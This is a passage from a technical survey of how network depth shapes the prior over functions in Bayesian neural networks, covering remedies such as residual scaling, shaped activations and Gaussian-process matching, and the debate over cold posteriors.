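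As on the sphere, the constant term's share of the variance grows with depth, and the rest of the variance shifts to higher frequencies. Frequencies of 3 or more account for 3% of this remaining variance at L = 2, 13% at L = 3 and 29% at L = 5. So apart from its overall level, the function becomes more complex with depth.

### Chaotic networks and generalisation

A preference for simple functions might accompany good generalisation without causing it. Testing this requires changing the preference, which is difficult in ReLU networks because the weight scale hardly affects that preference. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) used tanh instead. They sampled ten-layer networks with seven input bits and hidden width 40, raising the weight scale σ_w from 1 to 8 to move them further into the chaotic regime.

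At σ_w = 1, a function's probability fell as its complexity increased, much as it does for ReLU networks. At σ_w = 8, it fell more slowly but still steeply. The researchers estimate that the simplest functions remained about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function.

Even that preference was too weak to make simple functions more likely overall, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), their total probability is proportional to 2^((1−α)K). With α = 1, every level of complexity is about equally likely. With α = 0.9, functions of complexity 120 are together about 1,000 times as likely as those of complexity 20. The measured distribution over complexity was nearly flat at σ_w = 1 and strongly concentrated on complex functions at σ_w = 8.

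Mingard and colleagues then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no training errors, and tested them on the other 64. The network with σ_w = 8 did much worse than the other on simple targets, and both did poorly on very complex ones. Choosing at random among all functions that fit the training data did no better than guessing. Multiplying the prior over complexity by an estimate of the likelihood predicted the main features of the learned functions. This supports the view that the prior explains the difference in generalisation, which the weight scale could also have caused through its effect on gradient descent alone.

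The evidence on depth comes from tanh networks with 200 units per hidden layer, trained on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Test error increased with both the weight scale and the number of layers. For ten-layer networks on MNIST, the prior distribution of the critical sample ratio, the share of inputs that have a differently labelled input nearby, shifted strongly upwards between σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 2. No such measurement was reported for other depths, so the claim that extra layers make the prior more complex, and that this raises error, depends partly on the theory of chaotic networks.

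Under that theory, the preference can also vanish. If added layers drive the correlation between every pair of inputs to zero, the labels become independent and uniformly random, so every labelling is equally likely. Yang and Salman found that networks in some settings showed no apparent preference among functions, which Mingard and colleagues (2019) attribute to variances deep in the chaotic region. *Neural Redshift* (2024) studies networks with random weights and argues that a preference for simplicity depends on components such as ReLU and is not inherent in neural networks.

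### Separating simplicity from collapse

A preference for simple functions is useful only if it leaves complex functions enough probability for the data to select them. Mozeika, Li and Saad (2020) found in *Space of Functions Computed by Deep-Layered Machines* that random ReLU networks compute only constant Boolean functions in the limit of infinite depth. A prior that has collapsed in this way leaves complex functions too little probability, yet it would rate as the simplest possible by average entropy, average compressibility or distance to the other class. The full distribution over complexity reveals the collapse, because nearly all the probability is at the lowest value.

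The two effects develop at different speeds in an exactly solvable model from *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (Fink, 2026). The model replaces weighted sums with random Boolean functions. Each layer has k nodes, and every node computes a function of all k nodes in the layer below, with all such functions equally likely. The table gives the probabilities for k = 2, where L is the number of layers of nodes.

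| Output function | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two constant functions together | 12.5% | 33.2% | 49.8% | 62.3% |
| Each function with one or three 1s | 6.3% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Each function with two 1s | 6.3% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.3% |

The constant functions keep gaining probability with depth because later layers cannot separate inputs that already produce the same signals. Among the other functions, those with a more unequal split of 0s and 1s have an advantage of 29% at L = 2 and 33% at L = 3, and the ratio hardly changes after that. In *Exact distribution of the output of a deep-layered machine* (2026), Fink shows that for larger k this preference also settles before the constants dominate, which happens at a depth of order 2^k. Around that depth, all numbers of 1s between the two extremes are roughly equally likely.

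In this model, however, a function's probability depends only on its class balance, meaning how many inputs it maps to 1. Copying one bit is therefore as likely as taking the exclusive or (XOR) of two bits, which is 1 if the bits differ. At k = 7, copying a bit is also as likely as any particular patternless function that maps 64 inputs to 1.

ReLU networks with Gaussian weights do favour copying over XOR, but added layers erode the difference. For two bits coded as −1 and 1, the output is a sum of a constant, a multiple of each bit and a multiple of their product, which represents XOR. In wide networks without biases, the variance of the XOR coefficient, as a percentage of the variance of each single-bit coefficient, is:

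| L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 5 | L = 11 | L = 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 49% | 61% | 77% | 96% |

This change matters more for learning than the growing share of constant functions does. If the labels contain no errors, two training examples with different labels rule out both constant functions, whatever their prior probability. The predictions then depend on the relative probabilities of the functions that remain.

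With seven bits and L = 101, about 88% of wide ReLU networks sampled from the prior give all 128 inputs the same label. In the others, the output is close to a shared offset plus independent noise at each input, so the prior still favours unequal classes but, for given class sizes, makes all groupings of the inputs almost equally likely. Shallower ReLU networks produce constant functions less often, but their prior more strongly favours the kind of simplicity that helps predict new labels.

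## Ways to keep the function prior steady as layers are added

The generalised He rule keeps only the size of a network's outputs steady. As depth increases, correlations still drift, tails get heavier and narrow networks lose input directions. Some remedies change the architecture so that later layers still receive the input or alter their signals less. Others keep the architecture and change the weight distribution.

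### Feeding the input to every layer

Neal suggested connecting the input to every hidden layer, and Duvenaud and colleagues worked out the consequences for compositions of random functions. Each function takes both the previous function's output and the original input x, so a later function can separate two inputs that an earlier one has merged.

In one dimension, let s² be the variance of each function's slope in each argument. If the composition so far has slope D, adding a function gives a slope that is normal with mean zero and variance s²(1 + D²). The 1 comes from the direct connection to the input and stops the slope from shrinking to zero. At s² = π/2, an ordinary composition becomes constant as layers are added, but with input connections the distribution of the slope settles to a limit. The limit has very heavy tails, since the probability of a slope above t falls only as 1/t. This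 is consistent with a ten-layer draw with input connections that Duvenaud and colleagues found relatively smooth in some regions and rapidly varying in others.

In several dimensions, each layer multiplies the Jacobian by a random matrix and adds a second, independent matrix that restores sensitivity to every input direction. In five-dimensional examples with 25 and 50 layers, Duvenaud and colleagues found that the Jacobian's singular values stayed much closer in size than in ordinary compositions. But if the layers typically stretch small steps, the accumulated product outgrows the added matrix and one direction dominates again.

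The same connection changes the limit of the composed squared-exponential kernel. For two inputs a distance r apart, each step now maps the covariance k to exp(k − 1 − r²/2), so the limiting kernel satisfies

k − log k = 1 + ½‖x − x′‖².

The covariance is 0.90 at distance 0.1, 0.30 at distance 1 and 0.004 at distance 3, so the limiting prior no longer contains only constants. But at short distances r the covariance is close to 1 − r, which makes the limiting functions as rough as Brownian motion. After n steps the functions are still smooth, but the variance of their slope is n, so the connection makes them steadily rougher instead of letting them drift towards constants.

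Adding connections can make the prior less steady. Duvenaud and colleagues note that if every layer feeds the output directly, or feeds all later layers, the prior approaches independent noise as depth grows. In the first design, the squared distances between two inputs' features add up across layers. The squared distance at layer n shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, so the sum grows without limit.

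The roughness is avoidable, because it arises from adding the input on top of the full signal from the layer below. Suppose instead that every layer of a ReLU network takes 90% of its variance from the layer below and 10% from the input. If f is the ReLU correlation map and c₀ is the cosine between the inputs, the correlation c then tends to the solution of

c = 0.9f(c) + 0.1c₀.

The limit is 0.63 for orthogonal inputs and 0.94 for inputs with cosine 0.9, so the network still distinguishes near inputs from distant ones at any depth. The functions also keep the usual ReLU order of smoothness.

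This design also limits the tails. The input contributes a fixed amount of variance at every layer, so random fluctuations from distant layers fade. At width 100, the kurtosis of the output levels off at 3.8, whereas in an ordinary network it reaches 395 at L = 101. But below a width of 22, the fluctuations grow faster than they fade, and the kurtosis still increases without limit.

### Residual connections

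A residual network adds each layer's output to its input. One such block computes

h + √β Wφ(h),

where h is the vector of incoming signals, W is a random matrix with He scaling and √β is the multiplier of the branch Wφ(h). The branch has fresh weights, so in a wide network its covariance simply adds to that of h. For inputs of equal norm, a ReLU block multiplies the variance by 1 + β and changes the correlation from c to

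c + (β/(1 + β)) (f(c) − c).

Unscaled residual connections (β = 1) slow the drift in correlation but don't stop it. An ordinary layer changes the correlation by f(c) − c. A residual block changes it by half as much, because half of the new signal is a copy of the old one. For orthogonal inputs, the correlation is 0.71 after ten residual blocks, compared with 0.87 after ten ordinary hidden layers. The outputs also grow, because each block doubles the variance, making it 1,024 times larger after ten blocks.

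Smaller branches solve both problems. If a network with n blocks uses β = τ/n for a constant τ, the variance grows by a factor of at most e^τ, however many blocks there are. Each block changes the correlation by about (τ/n)(f(c) − c), so the total change also stays bounded. With τ = 1, the correlation for orthogonal inputs is 0.24 after ten blocks and tends to 0.25 as n goes to infinity. Since β is a variance, each branch is multiplied by √(τ/n), which is the usual 1/√n scaling. If the multiplier shrank as 1/n instead, the branches would have no effect in the limit and the network would become linear.

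*Stable ResNet* (Hayou, Clerico and colleagues, 2021) allows the multipliers to differ between blocks, as long as the sum of their squares stays bounded as depth grows. The kernel can then still represent varied functions at infinite depth.

The scaling also limits the heavy tails. Most of each signal passes through a block unchanged, so at width m each block adds randomness of only order β/m to the variance. These contributions total order τ/m, regardless of depth. Hayou and Yang (2023) proved in *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks* that with 1/√L scaling the covariance has the same limit however width and depth go to infinity, and that the pre-activations become Gaussian.

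This is consistent with the log-Gaussian limit of Li, Nica and Roy, who studied networks whose residual branches keep a fixed size relative to the signal. In these networks, randomness accumulates at every layer, and the ratio of depth to width again controls the tails. They also found that, on average, fewer than half of the ReLU units in such networks are active.

The drawback of the 1/√L scaling is that extra depth hardly changes the prior. With τ = 1, even an infinitely deep residual network changes the correlations less than a single ordinary ReLU layer does. To get a more strongly nonlinear prior, the modeller has to raise τ, which then serves the same purpose as adding depth to an ordinary network.

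### Activation functions adjusted to depth

Making the activation functions closer to linear the deeper the network is also limits the drift, without residual connections. An example is φ(z) = z + η|z|, which has slope 1 + η for positive inputs and 1 − η for negative ones. At η = 1 this is ReLU multiplied by 2. If the variance is held constant, a wide layer of these units changes the correlation 2η²/(1 + η²) times as much as a ReLU layer does. Choosing η² = τ/(2n) for n hidden layers therefore gives the same limiting correlations as a residual network with the same τ. With a hundred hidden layers and τ = 1, the slopes are about 1.07 and 0.93.

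Networks with such activation functions are called shaped networks. Hayou and colleagues suggest bringing critical tanh networks closer to linear as depth grows, which follows the same principle.

Shaping is much less effective at controlling the tails, because every layer still mixes all of its signals with new random weights. At width 100 and L = 101, shaping lowers the kurtosis from 395 to about 23, close to the value for a linear network. In *The Neural Covariance SDE*, Li, Nica and Roy (2022) found that as depth and width grow together, the covariance of a shaped network stays random and follows a stochastic differential equation, which describes how a quantity changes under continual random shocks.

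### Normalisation and attention

Normalisation layers rescale the network's signals. The simplest kind divides a layer's signals at each input by their root mean square. If the last hidden layer does this, its signals have a fixed total size, so the output at any single input is exactly Gaussian at every width and depth. But rescaling does not change the angle between the signals for two inputs, so the correlations still drift with depth and still fluctuate randomly at finite width.

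Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean across units. This has little effect on the pre-activations of a wide network, whose mean is already close to zero. But when applied after a ReLU, it removes the positive mean that makes the activations for orthogonal inputs correlated. The slope of the correlation map at c = 1 then rises from 1 to π/(π − 1), or about 1.47, so the network becomes chaotic.

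The next table compares ReLU networks with 100 hidden layers or blocks. It gives correlations for very wide networks and kurtosis for width 100.

| Network | Correlation, orthogonal inputs | Correlation, cosine 0.9 | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.996 | 0.997 | 395 |
| 10% of variance from the input | 0.63 | 0.94 | 3.8 |
| Residual, τ = 1 | 0.25 | 0.91 | about 3.3 |
| Shaped, τ = 1 | 0.25 | 0.91 | about 23 |
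| Signals divided by root mean square | 0.996 | 0.997 | 3 |

Attention layers, the main component of language models, replace the signal at each position in a sequence with a weighted average over positions. If random initial weights make this average nearly uniform, a single layer makes all positions almost identical. *The Shaped Transformer* (Noci, Li and colleagues, 2023) combines residual connections with an attention rule that mostly preserves each position's own signal. The covariance then has a well-defined limit governed by the ratio of depth to width, as in other shaped networks.

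### Choosing the function prior directly

A modeller can specify the desired function prior and search for a weight prior that produces it, instead of correcting one effect of depth at a time. Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020) use a Gaussian process as the target in *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*.

They motivate the method with functions drawn from tanh networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers, whose weights have independent N(0, 1) priors. As depth increases, the functions become horizontal lines. A shorter version of the work, *Functional Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks through Wasserstein Distance Minimization* (Tran, Milios and colleagues, 2021), gives the width as 50 units and notes that the heights of the lines vary widely.

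The wide-network theory predicts these flat samples. Tran and colleagues divide each weighted sum by the square root of the number of incoming signals, so their prior corresponds to ω² = s² = 1. For tanh, this setting is strongly ordered, with χ of about 0.40 and a depth scale of only 1.1 layers. The flatness therefore comes from these particular variances, and samples from a critical Gaussian prior would flatten much more slowly.

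To compare the two function priors, Tran and colleagues use the 1-Wasserstein distance between their values at a finite set of inputs. This distance equals the largest possible gap between the averages of a test function under the two distributions, over all test functions with slope at most 1. A second neural network, the critic, represents the test function. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Draw a set of inputs at which to compare the priors. For the regression problems there are 100, of which 70% come from the training data and the rest are uniformly random.
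2. Draw 128 functions from the Gaussian process and 128 from the network's prior, and evaluate them at these inputs.
3. Adjust the critic to widen the gap between its average outputs on the two samples, with a penalty that keeps its slope close to 1. Repeat this 200 times with fresh functions.
4. Use the critic to estimate the distance, and change the parameters of the weight prior by one gradient step to reduce it.

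The last step requires derivatives with respect to the prior's parameters. For Gaussian weights, the algorithm gets these by writing each weight as σε, where ε is standard normal, and differentiating with respect to σ. It needs only samples from the two priors, not formulas for their densities. An earlier method minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions. Minimising this divergence requires estimating the entropy of the network's outputs. In the comparison by Tran and colleagues, the earlier method improved the match for a few iterations and then made it worse.

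The simplest weight prior that Tran and colleagues tune uses independent Gaussians, and they adjust one weight variance and one bias variance per layer. A more flexible prior draws each layer's variances from inverse gamma distributions, and they tune the parameters of those distributions. The most flexible prior passes Gaussian weights through a series of learned transformations. It came closest to the target in a one-dimensional example, but its number of parameters grows with the number of weights, so they used it only for small networks.

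With Gaussian weights, the method can correct only the properties that the variances control. In a ReLU network without biases, the variances control only the output scale. Tran and colleagues report good matches mainly for smooth activation functions.

They then sampled posteriors for three image classifiers on CIFAR-10. The table shows the test accuracy, where "matched" means tuned to the Gaussian process and "random variances" means the inverse gamma version.

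| Prior or method | LeNet-5 | PreResNet-20 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Gaussian | 74.65% | 85.34% | 81.47% |
| Matched Gaussian | 75.15% | 86.86% | 83.34% |
| Fixed random variances | 75.22% | 87.26% | 86.03% |
| Matched random variances | 76.51% | 88.20% | 87.03% |
| Fixed Gaussian, tempered | 74.08% | 87.70% | 82.25% |
| Five separately trained networks | 71.13% | 87.77% | 81.96% |

A tempered posterior has been artificially sharpened, as if each training example had occurred several times. Matching improves accuracy in every case, and the gain for Gaussian weights is larger in the two deeper networks than in LeNet-5. But random variances often help more than matching. In VGG-16, random variances alone raise the fixed Gaussian prior's accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, and matching then adds another 1.0. On PreResNet-20 with Gaussian weights, the matched prior does worse than tempering.

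On the regression data sets, Tran and colleagues varied the number of hidden layers and found that the matched priors usually gave the best predictions at every depth. In a separate experiment in which the model was used to select its training examples, matching reduced the final error of Gaussian networks on protein data from 4.43 to 4.04, but raised it on energy data from 0.442 to 0.461.

Another option is to test variances on held-out data, but this soon requires a lot of computation. For a network with one hidden layer, Tran and colleagues tested 6,561 combinations of four variances, with nine candidate values for each. The search took almost three months of processor time, and the settings it found were only marginally better than the matched prior, which a laptop can compute. The matching uses training inputs but no targets.

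The choice of target is still a matter of judgement, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that no theory favours Gaussian processes. Matching a single Gaussian process exactly would also remove the random kernel that Pleiss and Cunningham credit with feature learning. In most experiments the target has a random length scale and amplitude, which keeps some of that randomness.

### Random variances for individual units

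Another change to the weight prior keeps the kernel random even at infinite width. In *Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, Lee, Ayed and colleagues (2022) give each hidden unit j its own random variance λⱼ, which all its outgoing weights share. Given the variances, the weights are independent Gaussians. The main assumption is that the sum of the λⱼ in a layer converges in distribution as the layer widens.

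The limit of this sum consists of a constant a, to which infinitely many units make negligible contributions, and possibly a random part, in which individual units keep a noticeable share. If λ₁, λ₂, … now denote these remaining individual variances, the kernel recursion becomes

K_{ℓ+1}(x, x′) = s² + ω²a E[φ(z)φ(z′)] + ω² Σⱼ λⱼφ(zⱼ)φ(zⱼ′),

where the pairs (z, z′) and (zⱼ, zⱼ′) are independent draws from the Gaussian process with kernel K_ℓ. The middle term is the ordinary recursion. The last is random, and it turns the limit into a mixture of Gaussian processes. If no unit keeps a noticeable share, this term vanishes and the usual Gaussian process returns.

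The limit depends strongly on the distribution of the variances. If λⱼ follows an inverse gamma distribution with mean 2/m and a fixed shape of 2, the variances average out, unlike Williams's single random variance for a whole layer, and the limit is an ordinary Gaussian process. If λⱼ is instead 1 with probability 2/m and zero otherwise, the number of active units tends to a Poisson distribution with mean 2. An infinitely wide layer then has two active units on average, and has none with probability 13.5%.

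In the mixture case, the network's outputs remain dependent on one another, so Aitchison's objection to infinitely wide networks no longer applies. Lee, Ayed and colleagues also show that if a is zero, the effect on the output of removing any fixed proportion of the units, starting with those of smallest variance, vanishes as width grows.

These priors do not make the function prior steadier as layers are added. For ReLU without biases, they can keep the output variance constant through a condition like He scaling. But the average kernel at each layer, given the one below, still follows the ordinary recursion, so nothing counteracts the drift in correlation. The tails also get heavier. In one example, the variances follow a beta distribution with a parameter β that controls how random the kernel is. Their formulas imply an output kurtosis of

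3(1 + 6/(2 + β))^(L−1).

At β = 10, the kurtosis equals that of an ordinary ReLU network of width 10, and it reaches 173 at L = 11 even though the layers are infinitely wide. To keep the kurtosis constant, β has to grow roughly in proportion to depth. If the variances have power-law tails, the output has infinite moments, but depth affects its far tail much less, because the power stays the same and each hidden layer after the first contributes only a logarithmic factor.

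For several inputs, Lee, Ayed and colleagues let the layers become infinitely wide one at a time, starting with the layer closest to the input. *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* gives conditions under which the order does not matter. It also proves that, with Gaussian noise and an invertible covariance matrix, the posterior in the wide limit can be written as a Gaussian mixture.

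### Gaussian process priors on the weights

Karaletsos and Bui, in *Hierarchical Gaussian Process Priors for Bayesian Neural Network Weights*, make all the weights depend on one another. Each unit has a short random code, and the weight between two units is a function of their codes, plus noise. The whole network shares this function, which is drawn from a Gaussian process, so units with similar codes have similar weights.

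Karaletsos and Bui do not derive an infinite-width limit, but the central limit argument fails because the hidden units' contributions, though independent given the shared function and the output unit's code, generally have a non-zero mean. Their sum therefore grows with the width m rather than √m. Dividing the output weights by m gives a finite limit in which the noise and the hidden units' codes average out, leaving only the shared function and the codes of the input and output units random. Because the shared function determines both the incoming and outgoing weights, this limit is generally not a Gaussian process.

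In a second version, the weights also vary with the network's input. This version multiplies the covariance of two weights by an auxiliary kernel that compares the inputs at which the network uses them. With a periodic auxiliary kernel, for example, the network computes roughly periodic functions. Because the input affects the weights of every layer, later layers can also separate inputs that earlier layers have merged, much as they can with direct input connections.

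Karaletsos and Bui tested both versions on 100 points from a sine-like function. Outside the range of the training data, a network with independent standard normal weights had a root mean square error of 4.34. The first version reduced this to 2.59, and the second, with a periodic kernel, reduced it to 0.12. An ordinary Gaussian process with a periodic kernel reached 0.11, so most of the improvement came from building periodicity into the prior. The experiment gives little evidence about the effect of depth, and neither version guarantees that the function prior stays the same as layers are added.

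## The argument that the change is harmless

Depth changes the function prior in several ways, but these changes could still have little effect on predictions. The argument for this has four premises:

1. A network of any fixed depth tends to a Gaussian process as its width grows.
2. With suitable scaling, wide ReLU networks of different depths have the same order of smoothness.
3. A finite network is close to a Gaussian process if its depth-to-width ratio L/m is small.
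4. The data outweigh whatever differences remain.

If all this is true, the effect of depth on the prior barely changes predictions. The first three premises are broadly correct, but none of them makes the priors at different depths equal, so the argument relies mostly on the data to make their differences unimportant.

### Each depth keeps its own kernel

As a network of any depth widens, its prior over functions approaches a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the depth. Hron and colleagues proved that the posterior also converges to that of the limiting Gaussian process, and their theorem covers Gaussian noise and the usual softmax likelihood for classification. Widening two networks of different depths therefore doesn't make their posteriors converge to the same limit.

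Hron and colleagues also proved that, as the layers widen, the posterior of any fixed set of weights that excludes the output bias tends to the same limit as its prior. Many tiny changes to a wide network's weights can therefore produce a very different function. Someone who compared individual weights before and after conditioning would wrongly conclude that the data had changed almost nothing.

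Wide networks of all depths share a weakness of Gaussian processes. *Leveraging tails for adaptation* (Agapiou, Castillo and Egels, 2026) cites a 2022 result by Giordano and colleagues that Gaussian processes, even with a well-chosen scale, can fail to learn compositional functions at the best possible rate. Compositional functions apply simpler functions one after another, as a deep network does. If depth in the prior helps with learning them, that help has to come from finite width.

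### Equal smoothness gives equal rates but different constants

The shared order of smoothness affects learning through the posterior's contraction rate, which is how fast the posterior concentrates around the true function as the number of observations n grows. Suppose the k-th coefficient of a Gaussian prior has standard deviation k^(−1/2−α), and the true function has smoothness β. In the simplest one-dimensional model, the error shrinks as n^(−β/(2α+1)) if α is larger than β, and as n^(−α/(2α+1)) otherwise.

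For wide ReLU networks with inputs on a circle, α is 3/2 at every depth L ≥ 3, so the rate at which the error shrinks is the same among these depths. If β is 1, that rate is n^(−1/4), compared with a best possible rate of n^(−1/3).

But a rate leaves out the constant factor, which does depend on depth. Agapiou and colleagues use a model in which the data measure each coefficient of the function separately, with noise variance 1/n. If a coefficient has prior variance μ, its posterior mean is a fraction μ/(μ + 1/n) of the measured value, which is one half when n = 1/μ. The table applies this calculation to the linear part of a function of 100 input bits, under the kernels of wide ReLU networks with He scaling.

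| Observations needed to recover half of a linear coefficient | L = 2 | L = 5 | L = 11 | L = 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output variance 1 | 200 | 710 | 3,000 | 700,000 |
| Variance around the constant part set to 1 | 140 | 230 | 380 | 2,500 |

In the second row, each prior is rescaled so that the non-constant part of the function has variance 1. Most of the difference in the first row is therefore due to scale, which the modeller can correct. After this correction, increasing L from 2 to 11 multiplies the number of observations by less than three, but increasing L from 2 to 101 multiplies it by about 18. The argument looks reasonable for moderate depths and poor for very large ones.

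### Small departures from a Gaussian process can grow

A single output of a ReLU network with depth L = 5 and width m = 100 is within about 0.04 of a Gaussian in total variation distance. But a data set involves many outputs at once, and Li, de Dios Pont and colleagues found that in deep linear networks the random covariance matrix depends on L/m multiplied by the number of inputs. With L = 5, m = 1,000 and 1,000 inputs, L/m is only 0.005, but the product is 5. A small depth-to-width ratio is therefore not enough to make the whole prior nearly Gaussian on a large data set.

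Conditioning on data can also magnify a small difference between priors. If the likelihood is scaled so that its largest possible value is 1, and two priors are within total variation distance δ, their posteriors are within δ/Z, where Z is the larger of the likelihood's averages under the two priors. Here δ must bound the distance between the joint distributions of the outputs at all the training inputs and the new input.

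In the rejection sampling of Hron and colleagues, Z is the fraction of prior draws that the sampler accepts. At width 1,000 and L = 4, it accepted 8,596 of two million draws, or 0.43%, so the bound on the posterior distance is 233 times the prior distance, even for their very small data set. Z usually gets much smaller with more data. So although more data is supposed to outweigh the prior, it can also make small differences between priors more important.

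This is a worst case, which arises if the priors differ most on the functions that the data favour. For example, an output more than six standard deviations from zero is about 70,000 times as probable under a ReLU network with L = 11 and m = 100 as under its Gaussian limit. If the modeller chooses a sensible output scale, targets this extreme should be rare, and the small distance between the priors is a fair guide to the distance between the posteriors.

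### What the data can outweigh

If a prior rules out the true function, data cannot correct it. For example, a ReLU network with L = 2 and no biases rules out a cubic wave.

Predictive uncertainty is a more common difficulty. Suppose we observe noise-free targets at n mutually orthogonal inputs to a wide ReLU network with output variance 1, and predict the output at another orthogonal input. If c is the prior correlation between any two of the outputs, the predicted mean is the average target multiplied by nc/(1 + (n − 1)c). The predictive variance is

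1 − nc²/(1 + (n − 1)c),

which tends to 1 − c as n grows.

| Observations | L = 2: mean, as a share of the average target | L = 2: standard deviation | L = 5: mean, as a share of the average target | L = 5: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.995 | 0.57 |

After 100 observations, the two depths predict almost the same mean, but their standard deviations still differ by nearly half. More data of this kind will not help, because each new input is orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Choosing scales that make the variance around the constant part equal at both depths does help.

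The modeller can also infer the scale from the data. *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* describes a recent result for networks in which the variance of the last layer's weights and the noise variance both follow an inverse gamma distribution. In the wide limit, the posterior is a Student-t process. Unlike a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, this process gives wider predictions when the observed targets are surprisingly large.

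### The dispute over cold posteriors

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, questioned whether the standard Gaussian prior is adequate for deep networks. They put an independent N(0, 1) prior on every weight of two models, a 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and a text classifier for film reviews. They then sampled from the posterior density raised to the power 1/T, where T is called the temperature. Setting T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and lowering T below 1 gives a more concentrated one, called a cold posterior.

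At T = 1, both models made worse predictions than a single network trained by gradient descent. The residual network improved markedly below T = 0.1, and the text classifier did best between about 0.01 and 0.2. A correct model with accurate sampling should on average do best at T = 1, so the result suggested a problem with the prior, the likelihood or the sampler.

Wenzel and colleagues suspected the prior as one possible cause of the cold posterior effect. Each residual network they drew from it gave high probability to a few classes, which were the same for all the training images. These classes varied from draw to draw, so the average over 100 draws was close to uniform. Results were similar with He scaling, and the cold posterior effect persisted at every prior variance they tried.

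Wilson and Izmailov replied in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that the one-class draws come from a badly chosen output scale. The softmax function, which turns outputs into class probabilities, gives probabilities near 0 or 1 when the outputs are large. They reproduced the effect with a weight variance of 10 and found much more even class probabilities with smaller variances. Even with a prior variance of 10, the posterior quickly corrected the scale in tests with 10, 100 and 1,000 training images.

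This reply explains the extreme confidence of the draws better than their agreement across images. In a ReLU network without biases, changing the weight variances rescales all outputs together, so it cannot change which class has the largest output. Whether two images get the same class depends on the correlation between their outputs. Wilson and Izmailov found an average correlation of about 0.9 across 100 CIFAR-10 images for a residual network and 0.82 for a linear model. If the outputs are Gaussian, the higher-scoring of two given classes differs between two images in 14% of draws at a correlation of 0.9 and in 19% at 0.82.

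They also accept that the prior covariance, unlike the scale, still affects the posterior even with very large data sets. Depth changes this covariance, so their defence of the Gaussian prior doesn't show that depth is harmless.

### Longer sampling runs and other weight priors

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that needs far more computation, and used the full data set at every step. The CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. At T = 1, the Bayesian residual network reached 89.6% test accuracy, compared with 83.4% for a single trained network and 88.5% for an ensemble of 50. On the film reviews, T = 1 gave better accuracy and log likelihood than any other temperature tested.

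Izmailov and colleagues attribute most of the cold posterior effect reported earlier to data augmentation, or training on randomly flipped or shifted copies of the images. These copies are not independent observations, so the usual likelihood does not describe them correctly. When Izmailov and colleagues ran the original code without augmentation, the effect disappeared.

Augmentation may not fully explain the effect. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) describes later work that built augmentation into a principled likelihood and still found the effect, and notes that the exact conditions for it have been hard to identify.

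The weight distribution made little difference in the tests of Izmailov and colleagues. On the film reviews, accuracy was 86.6% with Gaussian weights, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with the heavier-tailed logistic distribution. Each figure comes from only 80 posterior samples. A wide range of prior variances also worked well on both data sets. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the architecture affects the function prior more than the weight distribution does. This supports using Gaussian weights, but they did not vary depth, which is part of the architecture.

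Fortuin and colleagues also tried alternatives to independent Gaussian weights. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* reports that priors based on data seem to weaken the cold posterior effect in smaller models but strengthen it in larger ones. Tran and colleagues obtained improvements by matching a Gaussian process, which is further evidence that the function prior affects accuracy.

Izmailov and colleagues also tested their networks on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. Accuracy fell to 70.9%, compared with 77.0% for the ensemble. The training data contain little information about such images, so the prior has more influence on the predictions. Good accuracy on ordinary test images is therefore weak evidence that the prior no longer matters. However, this experiment does not show which feature of the prior caused the lower accuracy.

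### The experiments that varied depth

Wenzel and colleagues are the only ones in this dispute who varied depth. They trained fully connected networks of width 128 on CIFAR-10 and found that the best temperature fell as they added layers. It also fell as they widened three-layer networks.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of depth, because every weight had an N(0, 1) prior, so with ReLU units each added layer of width 128 multiplies the output variance by 64. Widening the network also increases the variance, but it brings the prior closer to Gaussian at a given scale. The growing output scale could therefore explain the effects of both depth and width, whereas heavier tails could explain only the effect of depth. Repeating the experiment with He scaling and without data augmentation would be more informative.

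In a smaller experiment, they generated 100 training examples from a random ReLU network with two layers of ten units. They then fitted networks with one, two and three such layers, using He scaling for the weights. All three did best at T = 1, including the two with the wrong number of layers. They ran the experiment to check the sampler, but the result also suggests that a small error in depth need not produce a cold posterior effect.

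### Heavy tails and unknown smoothness

Statistical theory suggests that changing the prior with depth could even help. A posterior adapts to unknown smoothness if it reaches nearly the best possible rate for every smoothness β in some range, without the modeller having to know β. A Gaussian process with a fixed kernel does not adapt, because it reaches the best rate only if α equals β.

Castillo and Egels proved in 2025 that heavy-tailed priors can adapt, including to compositional structure, as Agapiou and colleagues recount. Their result covers deep networks whose weights have polynomial tails, even when the networks are much larger than the data require. The depth must be at least of order log n, where n is the number of observations.

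Agapiou and colleagues study lighter tails, with densities proportional to exp(−|t|^p/p). This is a Gaussian for p = 2 and a Laplace distribution for p = 1, and smaller values of p give heavier tails. For independent coefficients with scales k^(−1/2−α), and α larger than β, the error shrinks as

n^(−β/(2β + 1 + p(α − β))).

As p approaches zero, this approaches the best possible rate. For p at most 1, they also proved that some functions in the class allow no faster rate.

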